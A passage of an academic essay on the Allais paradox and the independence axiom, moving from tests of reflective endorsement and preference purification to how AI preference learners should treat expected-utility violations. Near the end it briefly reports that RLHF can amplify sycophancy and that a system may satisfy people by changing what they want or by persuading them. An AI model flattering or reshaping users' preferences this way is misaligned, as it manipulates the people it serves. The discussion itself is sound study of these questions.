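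Gustafsson's opponents can also apply his method to incomplete preferences, as he does himself. Someone with no preference between A and B may exchange A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, without choosing against a preference. They can avoid the loss by remembering that they gave up A and refusing the second exchange. But if their choice may depend only on what can still happen, they have no reason to refuse. Giving up ordering therefore avoids Seidenfeld's objection to Rhoda, but it is still open to the objection from Gustafsson's principle.

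That principle resembles the third premise of the original case for independence but is easier to accept. Before the draw, tickets 12 to 100 may still win, and a person can say that they are part of the guarantee. After the announcement, they cannot win. Someone who rejects the premise before the draw may well accept the principle afterwards, and will then sometimes pay to limit their own later choices. Rejecting both avoids the fee, but the person then has to explain why tickets that can no longer win should still affect the choice.

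## Whether reflective endorsement shows what is rational or good for a person

Even if every experiment had found that nine in ten people gave up the Allais pattern once they understood the case for independence, researchers would know only what most people want after hearing a particular explanation. They would need a further premise to conclude that the original choices were irrational, and another to conclude that the new choices are better for the people who make them. The same would be true if nine in ten had refused to revise their choices.

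### Gilboa's test

One way to supply the first premise is to define rationality by the person's own reaction. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2010) counts behaviour as rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing it analysed, and as irrational if the analysis leaves them embarrassed by it or wanting to choose differently. For example, circular preferences are irrational for someone who regrets them once a decision theorist points out the circle. The analysis must not add new facts, so regretting a bet because it lost doesn't make the bet irrational.

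Gilboa wants economists to use the test to decide whether to teach a theory or change it. If people hear the analysis, are not bothered by it and keep behaving as before, the theory has failed as a norm as well as a description. Whether transitivity is more basic than independence then becomes an empirical question, and the answer may vary with education, profession or culture.

Gilboa himself describes an awkward case in which two people make the Allais choices and a decision theorist explains the independence axiom to them. One understands it and wants to change a choice, while the other does not follow it and changes nothing. By the definition, the first person chose irrationally and the second rationally. Gilboa accepts this result because he does not regard rationality as "a medal of honor" for clever people. Theorists are supposed to use the word to identify behaviour that will survive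 teaching.

But the case is a problem even for that purpose. The second person may follow a clearer explanation next week and revise at once. The original choice then becomes irrational, although nothing about it has changed. The theorist learned only that one explanation failed. Requiring the person to understand the argument first would help, but the theorist would then need a way to check understanding without treating agreement as proof of it.

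The test also gives odd results for people who are easy to persuade. Some of Humphrey and Kruse's subjects followed the sure-thing principle until they read Allais's case against it. Taken literally, the test implies that they were irrational to follow it. If some of them would have switched back after reading Savage's reply, the test implies that neither following the principle nor violating it is rational for them.

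Gilboa and his co-authors also distinguish two kinds of rationality. A decision is objectively rational if any reasonable person can be convinced that it is right, and subjectively rational if the person who made it cannot be convinced that it is wrong. Allais knew the arguments for independence and was never convinced, and Savage was equally unconvinced by the case for violating it. If both count as reasonable, neither following nor violating the axiom in Allais's problem is objectively rational, though both men's final choices could be subjectively rational. Whether either choice is objectively rational therefore depends on who counts as reasonable, which the definition does not specify.

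### Letting an experiment pick out the reflective subjects

Mongin takes up that question. His reading of Allais's rational man, as someone who follows general rules he is prepared to answer for, suggests looking for such people in an experiment. The rules they endorse would then gain some normative support. Mongin describes three procedures:

1. The researcher decides beforehand who is rational and observes what those people choose. Allais did this when he sent his questionnaire to people whose judgement he trusted.
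2. The experiment itself makes the selection. Subjects choose, judge general rules and choose again, and the researcher sets aside those whose last choices conflict with the rules they endorsed.
3. The experiment also investigates what rationality consists of. It might compare subjects who reflect alone with subjects who reflect in a group or with an interviewer, or test whether the consistent subjects are more cautious than average.

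Mongin prefers the second procedure for now, and thinks the third suits conflicts such as the one between Slovic and Tversky's two experiments. He would use new problems in the second round of choices to reduce the chance that someone passes the test out of inertia. Just repeating an earlier answer may then fail, and applying a rule requires thinking about how it bears on the new problem. This is better than asking people whether they still approve of what they chose.

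Under Mongin's guidelines, a subject passes if their last choices fit the rules they endorsed, whether or not their first choices did. Some people who choose at random will therefore pass, and they are more likely to pass if they endorsed independence than if they endorsed a rule that calls for the Allais pattern. With one Allais problem in the last round, the chances are 1 in 2 and 1 in 4, respectively. With three problems, they fall to 1 in 8 and 1 in 64, so the researcher needs several problems before comparing how many consistent supporters each rule has.

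A deeper difficulty is that people can consistently follow a bad rule. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects, for example, selected the opposite of independence and revised their choices to fit it. They could pass a test of only whether choices match an endorsed rule. To exclude them, the researcher has to judge the rule itself.

Even if the selection works, the experiment would almost certainly find some reflective people who consistently endorse independence and others who consistently reject it. Those who reject it would count against the claim that rationality requires independence, and those who endorse it would count equally against Allais's suggestion that rationality sometimes forbids following it.

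### Arguments, polls and predictions

Many researchers would object to taking norms from subjects at all. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, describes the field as applied psychology that aims to improve judgements and decisions. Researchers need a criterion to tell whether a decision is good, and normative models exist mainly to provide one. This leads to an objection to Gilboa and Mongin, which is that researchers who take the criterion from a poll of people's judgements cannot discover that most people judge badly. So an argument has to establish the norm, and the experiment can only measure how far people depart from it.

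*How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies that an intuition about a particular choice directly justifies or undermines a principle. On this view, someone still liking Gambles 1 and 4 is no evidence against independence, although a reason for liking them might be. This conflicts with Savage's method, which let a person keep a first impression and give up the axiom.

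The objection is right about head counts. If 60% of subjects reject an axiom after reading one page about it, that figure adds nothing to whatever reasons they had. But the case for independence rests partly on the premise that a gamble matters only for its separate results. No further proof makes people accept this premise, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Experiments can show whether people who reject the axiom are rejecting this premise or have misread the gambles. They can also reveal reasons theorists have overlooked. For both purposes, the useful evidence is what people say in defence of their choices, which most of the experiments did not collect.

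Economists have also used the appeal of an axiom to predict that people will act in line with it. Friedman and Savage do this by assuming, without support, that people rarely act against principles they would not deliberately violate. Starmer (2004) challenges this assumption in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*.

Starmer's first counterexample is Savage, who violated the most important principle of his own theory. A critic could answer that Savage's mistake was to accept the principle. Starmer therefore adds a case in which hardly anyone defends the violation. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain option, now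 worded as 400 people dying.

Starmer thinks introspection cannot supply the missing evidence, since people convinced that they would never deliberately break a rule will tend to imagine themselves obeying it. He allows that markets might in principle push behaviour towards the axioms. In some repeated auctions, for instance, the gap between people's buying and selling prices for the same thing shrinks. But he finds little direct evidence that markets bring choices closer to expected utility. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory results support his criticism, because subjects violated the axioms they had selected about as often as those they had declined.

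Someone may therefore sincerely endorse the independence axiom and go on making Allais choices for years. An adviser who wants to help that person has to decide whether to act on the endorsement or the choices.

### Reconstructing what people would have chosen without error

Many behavioural economists would rely on the preferences they think the person would have had without errors of reasoning, rather than on the person's choices or stated principle. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification.

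Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a version that applies directly to the Allais problem. In 2001, the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical gambles with health, and the answers violate expected utility. The proposed remedy has three steps:

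1. Fit a descriptive model, cumulative prospect theory, to the answers. It includes a utility function and a function that gives probabilities more or less weight than their size.
2. Treat the weighting function as a bias and replace it with the plain probabilities. (The method also removes any extra weight on losses.)
3. Choose the treatment with the highest expected utility, using the utilities that remain.

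For gambles that only involve gains, the model uses the same formula as Buchak's theory, so Rhoda can stand in for the patient. She squares the probabilities, values $500,000 at 0.6 and chooses Gambles 1 and 4. With unsquared probabilities, 0.6 is well below the 10/11 threshold for preferring Gamble 1, so the corrected Rhoda chooses Gambles 2 and 4. The same would be true of anyone with her weighting who makes the Allais choices, because they value $500,000 at less than about 0.83. Savage had made the opposite correction.

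Infante and colleagues question whether people who make Allais's choices are making an error. These people behave as if they had the probabilities wrong, but the problem states the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly. They would be making a mistake if they were trying to calculate expected utility and put the wrong numbers into the formula, but few people choose that way. Buchak regards the same weighting function as representing a legitimate attitude to risk, and the patient's choices fit her interpretation just as well.

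The wider criticism is that purification treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they reach the person's choices. Infante and colleagues point out that nobody has explained what reasoning would produce the inner agent's preferences. In their example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

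If SuperReasoner had to fill the gap by inventing a fixed preference, that preference would be arbitrary, not one that Joe already had. The same problem arises with an ordinary person who makes Allais's choices, since consistency alone does not determine which choice to change.

Defenders of purification can give up the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes basing purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on the process that produces them. This avoids doubtful psychology, but structural rationality still requires only consistency, and more than one set of choices would satisfy that requirement.

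Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment may have to assign one home to a worker who has two, but need not claim that it is the true one. Similarly, a doctor could adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility because the decision requires a workable model. The doctor would then be responsible for the adjustment and could not say that the patient really wanted it.

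### What observed revisions add, and where they depend on the argument

The best reply to Infante and colleagues is to ask people what they prefer instead of trying to reconstruct their preferences. Benjamin and colleagues showed students their own conflicting choices and let them decide which to change. The researchers didn't have to assume that a consistent agent was hidden inside the students, or even that the final preference had existed before the experiment. A doctor can likewise show a conscious patient their conflicting answers. If the patient understands both options, changes one answer and still agrees with the change a month later, the doctor has a good reason to act on the new answer.

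This reply works well when people reach the same view however the conversation goes. It works less well for the Allais and Ellsberg problems, where people's answers seem to depend on which argument they hear, as in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment and the experiment on Raiffa's coin. An adviser who chooses the argument can therefore influence the preference they claim to respect, much as a cafeteria manager influences Joe by moving the cake.

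Bernheim and Rangel's rule for such cases offers a partial solution. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the planner relies on a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and otherwise accepts that the ranking is unclear. One could treat which argument a person reads as an irrelevant circumstance. Someone who takes Gamble 1 after reading either side would then count as preferring it, and someone whose answer varies would have no settled preference for an adviser to follow. But an argument, unlike a shelf position, can be relevant to the choice. If one argument is sound and the other confused, the answer given after reading the sound one should count for more, so the adviser has to judge which argument is sound.

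### Current criteria for improvable choices

Bernheim and colleagues try to state what an observer would need to know before overruling a choice. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of what the person cares about and perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. Not every improvable choice is a mistake, because a person who saves effort with a rough shortcut may be acting sensibly even if someone with more time could choose better for them. The definition also doesn't assume expected utility, so if Rhoda cares about having a guaranteed minimum, the planner has to take that into account.

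Under Bernheim and colleagues' criteria, evidence of a misunderstanding is a reason not to treat a choice as a guide to the person's values, but a lack of such evidence doesn't prove the choice sound. This handles Gilboa's second person better than his own test does, because an observer can say that nobody has shown that the choice could be improved, without calling it rational. Bernheim and colleagues also consider wrongly flagging a good choice worse than missing a bad one, since a planner may use the result to override people.

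They compared three methods on simple gambles, including common-ratio problems. In one problem, subjects chose between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In its counterpart, subjects chose between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. The main experiment had 999 subjects.

Before choosing, some subjects filled in a table with the probability and prize of each outcome, and they got 11% of these tables wrong. Where the tables were right, the share taking the safer option was 15 percentage points higher in problems with a certain option than in versions with the probabilities scaled down. This gap was only 8 points where the tables were wrong, so misreading the gambles does not explain the common-ratio effect.

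Subjects rated how confident they were in each choice. They were less confident in the choices that did not show the effect, which counts against those choices if low confidence is a sign of error. But when the researchers asked people to explain their doubts, many were only unsure whether they would win, or found the options about equally good.

One way to test whether the common-ratio effect is an error is to look for the same pattern of choices in problems without risk. In a matching set of problems, every ticket in an option paid the same amount, which subjects had to calculate (for example, 0.8 × $30), so these problems had a correct answer. Some subjects showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the common-ratio effect is also an error. However, some had not noticed that the risk was gone. Among choices that subjects properly understood, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless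 problems but remained strong in the risky ones.

The second and third methods lead to opposite conclusions about the common-ratio effect, and Bernheim and colleagues consider neither reliable in its current form. The first is more trustworthy, but it missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the riskless problems, so it probably also misses some poor choices between gambles. Some of the choices that produce the common-ratio effect may still be errors that no current method can detect.

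Better methods would help with people who misunderstand their options or fail to pick the one they consider best, but not with someone who understands the gambles, has followed Savage's argument and still wants Gambles 1 and 4 because a guarantee matters to them. An observer who called that choice improvable would have to show that the person has the wrong objective. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove this, because the person already acknowledges every fact the observer could cite.

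## Whether AI preference learners should correct violations

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices or judgements so that an AI system can act on it. This requires an assumption about how choices relate to wants, and when someone violates the expected utility axioms, different assumptions lead the system to make different choices on their behalf. A human adviser who cannot tell whether a client's choice is a mistake can simply carry it out. The system has a harder task because it must apply what it has learned to decisions people have not yet faced.

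### The noisy-choice model

The most common assumption is that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip. Developers rely on it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of responses and the system fits a numerical reward to their answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual logistic formula. For gambles, with EU standing for expected utility, it becomes

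P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(EU(A) − EU(B)))).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the better option. If β is 200 and A's utility is 0.01 higher than the alternative's, they choose A about 88% of the time. The learner searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

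Suppose the record comes from someone who faces both Allais problems 50 times and takes Gambles 1 and 4 every time. As before, let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be x and that of $2,500,000 be 1. The safer gamble's advantage is 0.11x − 0.10 in both problems, so the model has to give the safer gamble the same probability, s, in both. The probability of taking the safer gamble in the first problem and the riskier one in the second is then s(1 − s). Its maximum is 1/4, which it reaches only when s = 1/2, meaning x = 10/11 (about 0.909).

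The learner therefore settles on 0.909 and predicts a 50% chance of each option in both problems, even though the person gave the same two answers 50 times. The model cannot represent a firm preference for both gambles, so it treats the person as nearly indifferent. If β is also unknown, β = 0 fits the record equally well, which would mean the person chooses at random and x could have any value.

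The estimate also depends on how often each problem comes up, even when the person's answers to each stay the same. With β fixed at 500, if the person faces the first problem 90 times and the second 10 times, the best estimate of x is 0.949, which implies a preference for Gambles 1 and 3. If the counts are reversed, the estimate is 0.869, which implies a preference for Gambles 2 and 4.

These mistakes also affect other decisions. Suppose the choices come from Rhoda, the imaginary follower of risk-weighted expected utility who squares probabilities, and that her x is 0.6. She is then offered either a 50% chance of $500,000 or a 40% chance of $2,500,000. She values the first at 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the second at 0.16, so she prefers the second. A learner that has estimated x at 0.909 values them at 0.455 and 0.40, so it chooses the first for her. With β at 500, it assigns a probability of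 almost 1 to that being the option she would choose.

People who rate chatbot responses rarely face anything like an Allais problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters mostly judge how well a response meets some standard, such as helpfulness. Violations of independence matter more for systems that drive, invest or choose treatments on someone's behalf, where each option can turn out in several ways.

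### Which choice should the learner change?

A more flexible learner can estimate a weighting of probabilities along with the utilities, but only if it asks the right questions. Suppose Rhoda compares only gambles that pay a single prize or nothing. She prefers a chance p of $500,000 to a chance q of $2,500,000 when 0.6p² > q², or equivalently when 0.775p > q. Her answers match those of an expected utility maximiser with x = 0.775, who would choose Gamble 2 over Gamble 1, but Rhoda chooses Gamble 1. To detect her weighting, the learner needs choices that involve a gamble like Gamble 2, which has three possible results.

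Even after the learner has asked enough questions to know that Rhoda squares probabilities and that her x is 0.6, its designers have to decide whether the squaring is a bias or part of what she values. If they class it as a bias, the system removes it, as economists once proposed for an unconscious patient's survey answers. Otherwise, the system leaves it in. Savage interpreted his own choices in another way, trusting his preference for the sure fortune and treating his answer to the second problem as the mistake.

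| Interpretation of the two choices | Inferred x | What the system picks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility plus random slips | 0.909 | No preference in either problem |
| Weighting is a bias | 0.6 | Gambles 2 and 4 |
| Weighting is part of the person's values | 0.6 | Gambles 1 and 4 |
| The second answer was a mistake | Above 0.909 | Gambles 1 and 3 |

A designer who insists on the independence axiom can rule out the combination of Gambles 1 and 4, but the axiom doesn't determine which of the two corrections to make. One makes Rhoda bolder and the other makes her more cautious. *On rereading Savage* (2021) praises Savage's reversal as a sign that the axioms have the "power to correct our subjective preferences". The axiom showed Savage that his preferences conflicted, but he used his own taste to decide which one to change. A system that corrects Rhoda without asking her has to make that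 decision for her.

There may also be no violation to correct. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formally redescribes outcomes so that each includes what the person would have received from the other option. It shows that typical choices in a common-ratio problem, with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, violate independence when outcomes are sums of money but can satisfy it when they include these comparisons. A preference learner that used such outcomes could fit many Allais choosers without a weighting function. But it would then treat regret as something the person wants to avoid, and the designers would again have to decide whether to respect that wish.

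### Separating values from errors

Researchers first tried to improve on models that treat mistakes as random by modelling particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She could have gone to a nearer branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, so the learner infers that she probably preferred the café and gave in to temptation. In another, someone eats doughnuts two times out of three. A learner without a model of temptation concludes that they prefer doughnuts, but this one assigns a 59% probability that they prefer the café.

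Evans and his co-authors compared these inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 judges gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it. The detour is particularly good evidence because someone who walks further to avoid a doughnut shop shows that they regard the doughnuts as a temptation.

Their learner does not cover attitudes to risk, but a designer could replace impatience with a weighting function. The data would then determine how strong the weighting is, but the designer would already have decided that it is an error. The detour test could even support the opposite decision. Sophisticated Rhoda pays to cancel her own later option of taking the riskier gamble. If a real person did that, the same reasoning would suggest that she values caution and that her later boldness is the temptation.

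Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner. Even a system that could predict everything Rhoda will ever do could not rule out the following explanations:

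- She wants nothing, and takes Gambles 1 and 4 out of fixed habit.
- She wants exactly to take Gambles 1 and 4, and does so perfectly.
- She wants to avoid taking them, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate these three explanations. Each is barely more complex than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest available, and a sensible account of human values and biases is more complicated. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account also produces an opposite account that is about as simple. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so the argument holds only for languages they consider reasonable.

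This is worse than the ambiguity with people who never make mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even ideal behaviour in a fixed environment leaves the reward function partly undetermined, but the reward functions that fit it all recommend that behaviour. When the person may be making mistakes, the reward functions that fit their behaviour can recommend opposite actions.

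Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply. They find some hope in how often people agree about when someone is being irrational. People agree about Alice's doughnut, but Savage and Allais both fully understood the Allais problem and still disagreed about which choices were mistakes. Asking the person also requires an assumption, because the answer is more behaviour to interpret. But most people would at least find it reasonable to assume that considered answers can be trusted.

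### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

Recent papers model human departures from expected utility in more detail and differ on whether to remove them. Tung, Wu and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026). Each of the robot's seven possible movements could lead to many results, including a collision. Simulated users compared the movements, some by expected utility and some by cumulative prospect theory, which gives extra weight to losses and unlikely events. Under the milder of two settings, a 1% chance counts as roughly 6% to 8%.

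When the simulated users followed prospect theory, a learner that allowed for this chose much better movements than one that assumed expected utility, which remained worse even with more data. When the users maximised expected utility, the learner that assumed it did best. Because no humans took part, the experiment shows only how a right or wrong model of its users affects a learner.

Tung and her co-authors judged each learner against the movement the simulated user would have chosen, with the weighting included. They therefore rewarded the robot for respecting the user's caution, although they also describe it as a bias. Another engineer could take the same learner, remove the weighting and call the result the user's real values. Better models of choice can make either policy more accurate without showing which is right.

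*Humanline* (2025) deliberately keeps the weighting. It adapts the training of language models to how people perceive probabilities, so that a 20% chance of winning $100 might count as 30% and a 60% chance of winning $50 as 50%. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a bias influenced each human comparison, and lower β for the suspect ones so that they count for less. They tested this on questions with known right answers, including one in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Models trained this way gave the unbiased answer more often, even when biased answers outnumbered unbiased ones by three to one in the training data.

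The method would have trouble with the Allais pattern because it judges one comparison at a time, and choosing Gamble 1 or Gamble 4 violates independence only when the two choices are combined. A judge that regards the appeal of certainty as a bias would discount the choice of Gamble 1, leaving the learner with Gamble 4 and an x below 10/11. A judge that thinks people neglect small differences in probability would discount the choice of Gamble 4 and push x above 10/11. Either way, the correction would come from the judge's opinion about gambles, and Rhoda would have no way of knowing it had been made for her.

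Leaving systematic errors in the data is also risky. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the learned reward comes to favour agreement when raters prefer responses that agree with them. Strongly optimising this reward can then make a model more sycophantic than the ratings alone would suggest. If caution about small risks is an error, a system trained to maximise approval from cautious people could become excessively cautious in the same way.

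Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that some methods can recover the preferences of a person whose choices improve over time, but that in other cases no method can guarantee this. These methods would suit the students who removed most of their inconsistencies when they compared their retirement choices. They are harder to apply to Humphrey and Kruse's subjects, who switched in both directions, because nobody can say which of them were improving.

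Other researchers help people form a view before the system learns it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to hold a reflective dialogue with each user about how an AI agent should act. It assumes that people in new situations often have no ready-made preferences and work them out by reflecting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts this but warns that if preferences form during the interaction, a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. We cannot tell this apart from respecting them by measuring satisfaction alone.

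### Aiming at reflective preferences

If people's present choices are an unreliable guide, a system could aim instead at the preferences they would have after reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known version of this idea, extends it to all of humanity. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be.

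The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps him by giving him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. The example is convincing because Fred lacks a single fact and his aim is clear. Someone who takes Gambles 1 and 4, however, already knows every prize and probability. To extrapolate their choice, a system must predict how they would respond to an argument, and people respond differently to the same argument.

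Yudkowsky's definition, as quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, partly allows for this because it covers only wishes on which the extrapolation converges. The same essay argues that convergence is doubtful, contrasting a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover.

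Current versions of Yudkowsky's idea are less demanding. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, sets a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. These are useful for almost any goal, and developers can check accuracy today without predicting what an idealised humanity would want. Beyond that minimum, the paper leaves room for people's differing values. On this approach, a system should presumably tell Rhoda if she has misread a probability, because accuracy is part of the minimum. Her wish for a guarantee seems to fall outside it, so the system would have no mandate to change that wish.

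Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial improvement on observed choices. A system could model people as thinkers with limited time and infer what they would want if they thought harder. But some changes of mind are not corrections, because a person can come to value different things without learning anything. They also find it unclear how to put the more abstract ideals into practice. Instead, they would have a system follow the standards of its role, which for a general assistant are those of a good assistant. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without manipulating them or pretending to know which option is better.

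Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this by arguing that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, but most of their argument concerns completeness. Gustafsson's case for independence relies on completeness, so it weakens if a rational person can neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. That does little to defend someone who firmly prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to defending such a person when they question Gustafsson's principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice.

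The ideal of a good assistant also doesn't settle what an AI should do in practice, because someone still has to specify whether a good assistant points out a violation of independence, and in what words. Two years later, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same critique and reports that methods for training language models still treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

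The revision experiments give rough evidence that AI preference learners could target people's reflective preferences for choices like those in Benjamin and colleagues' investment problem, where most of the improvement in consistency lasted. Reflective preferences are a much less suitable target in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, where people's answers seemed to depend on which arguments they had heard.

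So a system that predicted Rhoda's reflective preference perfectly might find one answer if she read Savage first and another if she read Allais first. There would then be no single answer to what she would want after reflection, and a designer who chose her reading list would also be choosing her preference. Longer reflection might bring the answers together, but none of the experiments went on long enough to show this. A designer might instead trust the choices that took people longest, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for inferring preferences in general. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, this would favour the people who dropped the independence axiom over those who changed their choices to fit it, but the people who dropped it may have taken longer simply because they were confused.

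The system may also argue for the axioms itself, and it could be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy more than elite debaters did. If most people accept independence after such a system explains it, their acceptance may reflect the skill of the explanation more than the merits of the axiom.

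### Four policies

A designer who has to choose now can have the system correct violations silently, explain them and ask the user whether to correct them, leave them uncorrected, or act only where the plausible interpretations of the user's preferences agree.

Silent correction makes most sense where an error is clear and nobody is available to ask. A developer with a million old comparisons cannot go back to the raters, and few raters would defend judging a feminist bank teller more probable than a bank teller. People also make too many small decisions to want to discuss each one. If a navigation system detects that a driver has misread a road sign, it should use the correct reading. But people cannot object to corrections they never see. With the Allais pattern, the system would also have to choose between two opposite corrections. Bernheim and colleagues found that misreading the gambles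 did not explain the closely related common-ratio effect. A designer who silently corrects the Allais pattern is therefore imposing a view about risk and presenting it as the user's own.

Explaining the conflict and asking is the only policy under which the person decides which choice to change. It also lets them say that they reject the axiom, or that the money prizes leave out something they care about, neither of which a learner could infer from the choices alone. The main drawback is that the system can change the answer through which conflicts it raises, how it draws the table and which argument it puts first. To make this influence easier to detect, designers could borrow some protections from the experiments, such as giving both arguments in random order, testing whether the person would accept the opposite rule just as readily, and offering to restore the original choice a few weeks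 later. But these would take more of the person's time than most decisions are worth.

The argument for keeping violations is that an agent acting for someone should take the risks that person would take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes this as intuitive, since most people are averse to risk in ways that expected utility does not allow, but questions whether the conclusion is straightforward. One reason for doubt is that a system that keeps every violation also keeps mistakes that people would gladly correct. Another arises when the system makes many decisions.

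Suppose the system makes 100 independent choices for Rhoda, each between 40 units of utility for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, and that the units add up. Because she squares probabilities, she values a single gamble at 25, so a system that copies her attitude takes the sure 40 every time and collects 4,000. If it gambled every time, the total would average 5,000 and fall below 4,000 only about 2% of the time. Squaring probabilities means valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws, so Rhoda would value the whole series of gambles at about 4,720. By her own standard, the system should have taken all 100 gambles. To keep her attitude to risk, the designer must therefore know whether she applies it to each choice or to the whole series, and her answers to single problems do not show this.

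The most cautious policy is to act without asking only when all plausible interpretations of a person's choices recommend the same action. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel's planner relies only on preferences that hold when circumstances change. The table applies the cautious policy to Rhoda, with x set to 0.95 if her second Allais answer was the mistake.

| Choice | Weighting is a bias (x = 0.6) | Weighting is a value (x = 0.6) | Second answer was a mistake (x = 0.95) |
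|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for certain, or a 50% chance of $2,500,000 | Safer | Safer | Safer |
| A 10% chance of $500,000, or a 9.9% chance of $2,500,000 | Riskier | Riskier | Riskier |
| A 50% chance of $500,000, or a 40% chance of $2,500,000 | Riskier | Riskier | Safer |
| Gamble 1 or Gamble 2 | Riskier | Safer | Safer |
| Gamble 3 or Gamble 4 | Riskier | Riskier | Safer |

The system can make the first two choices for her without settling whether rationality requires independence, but it has to refer the other three back to her. This policy gives the designer the least room to impose a view, and the system can still handle the many ordinary decisions in which one option is better on any sensible interpretation.

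A system that acts only when all plausible interpretations of Rhoda's choices agree does nothing in the cases where she most needs help. The designer must also decide which interpretations count as plausible. If the list includes Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who always does the opposite of what she wants, the interpretations will never agree and the system will never act. If the list is too short, the system will in effect correct her choices silently. Some decisions also cannot wait for an answer. A robot that meets a pedestrian in a corridor has to move or stop, and stopping is also a choice about how much risk to accept.
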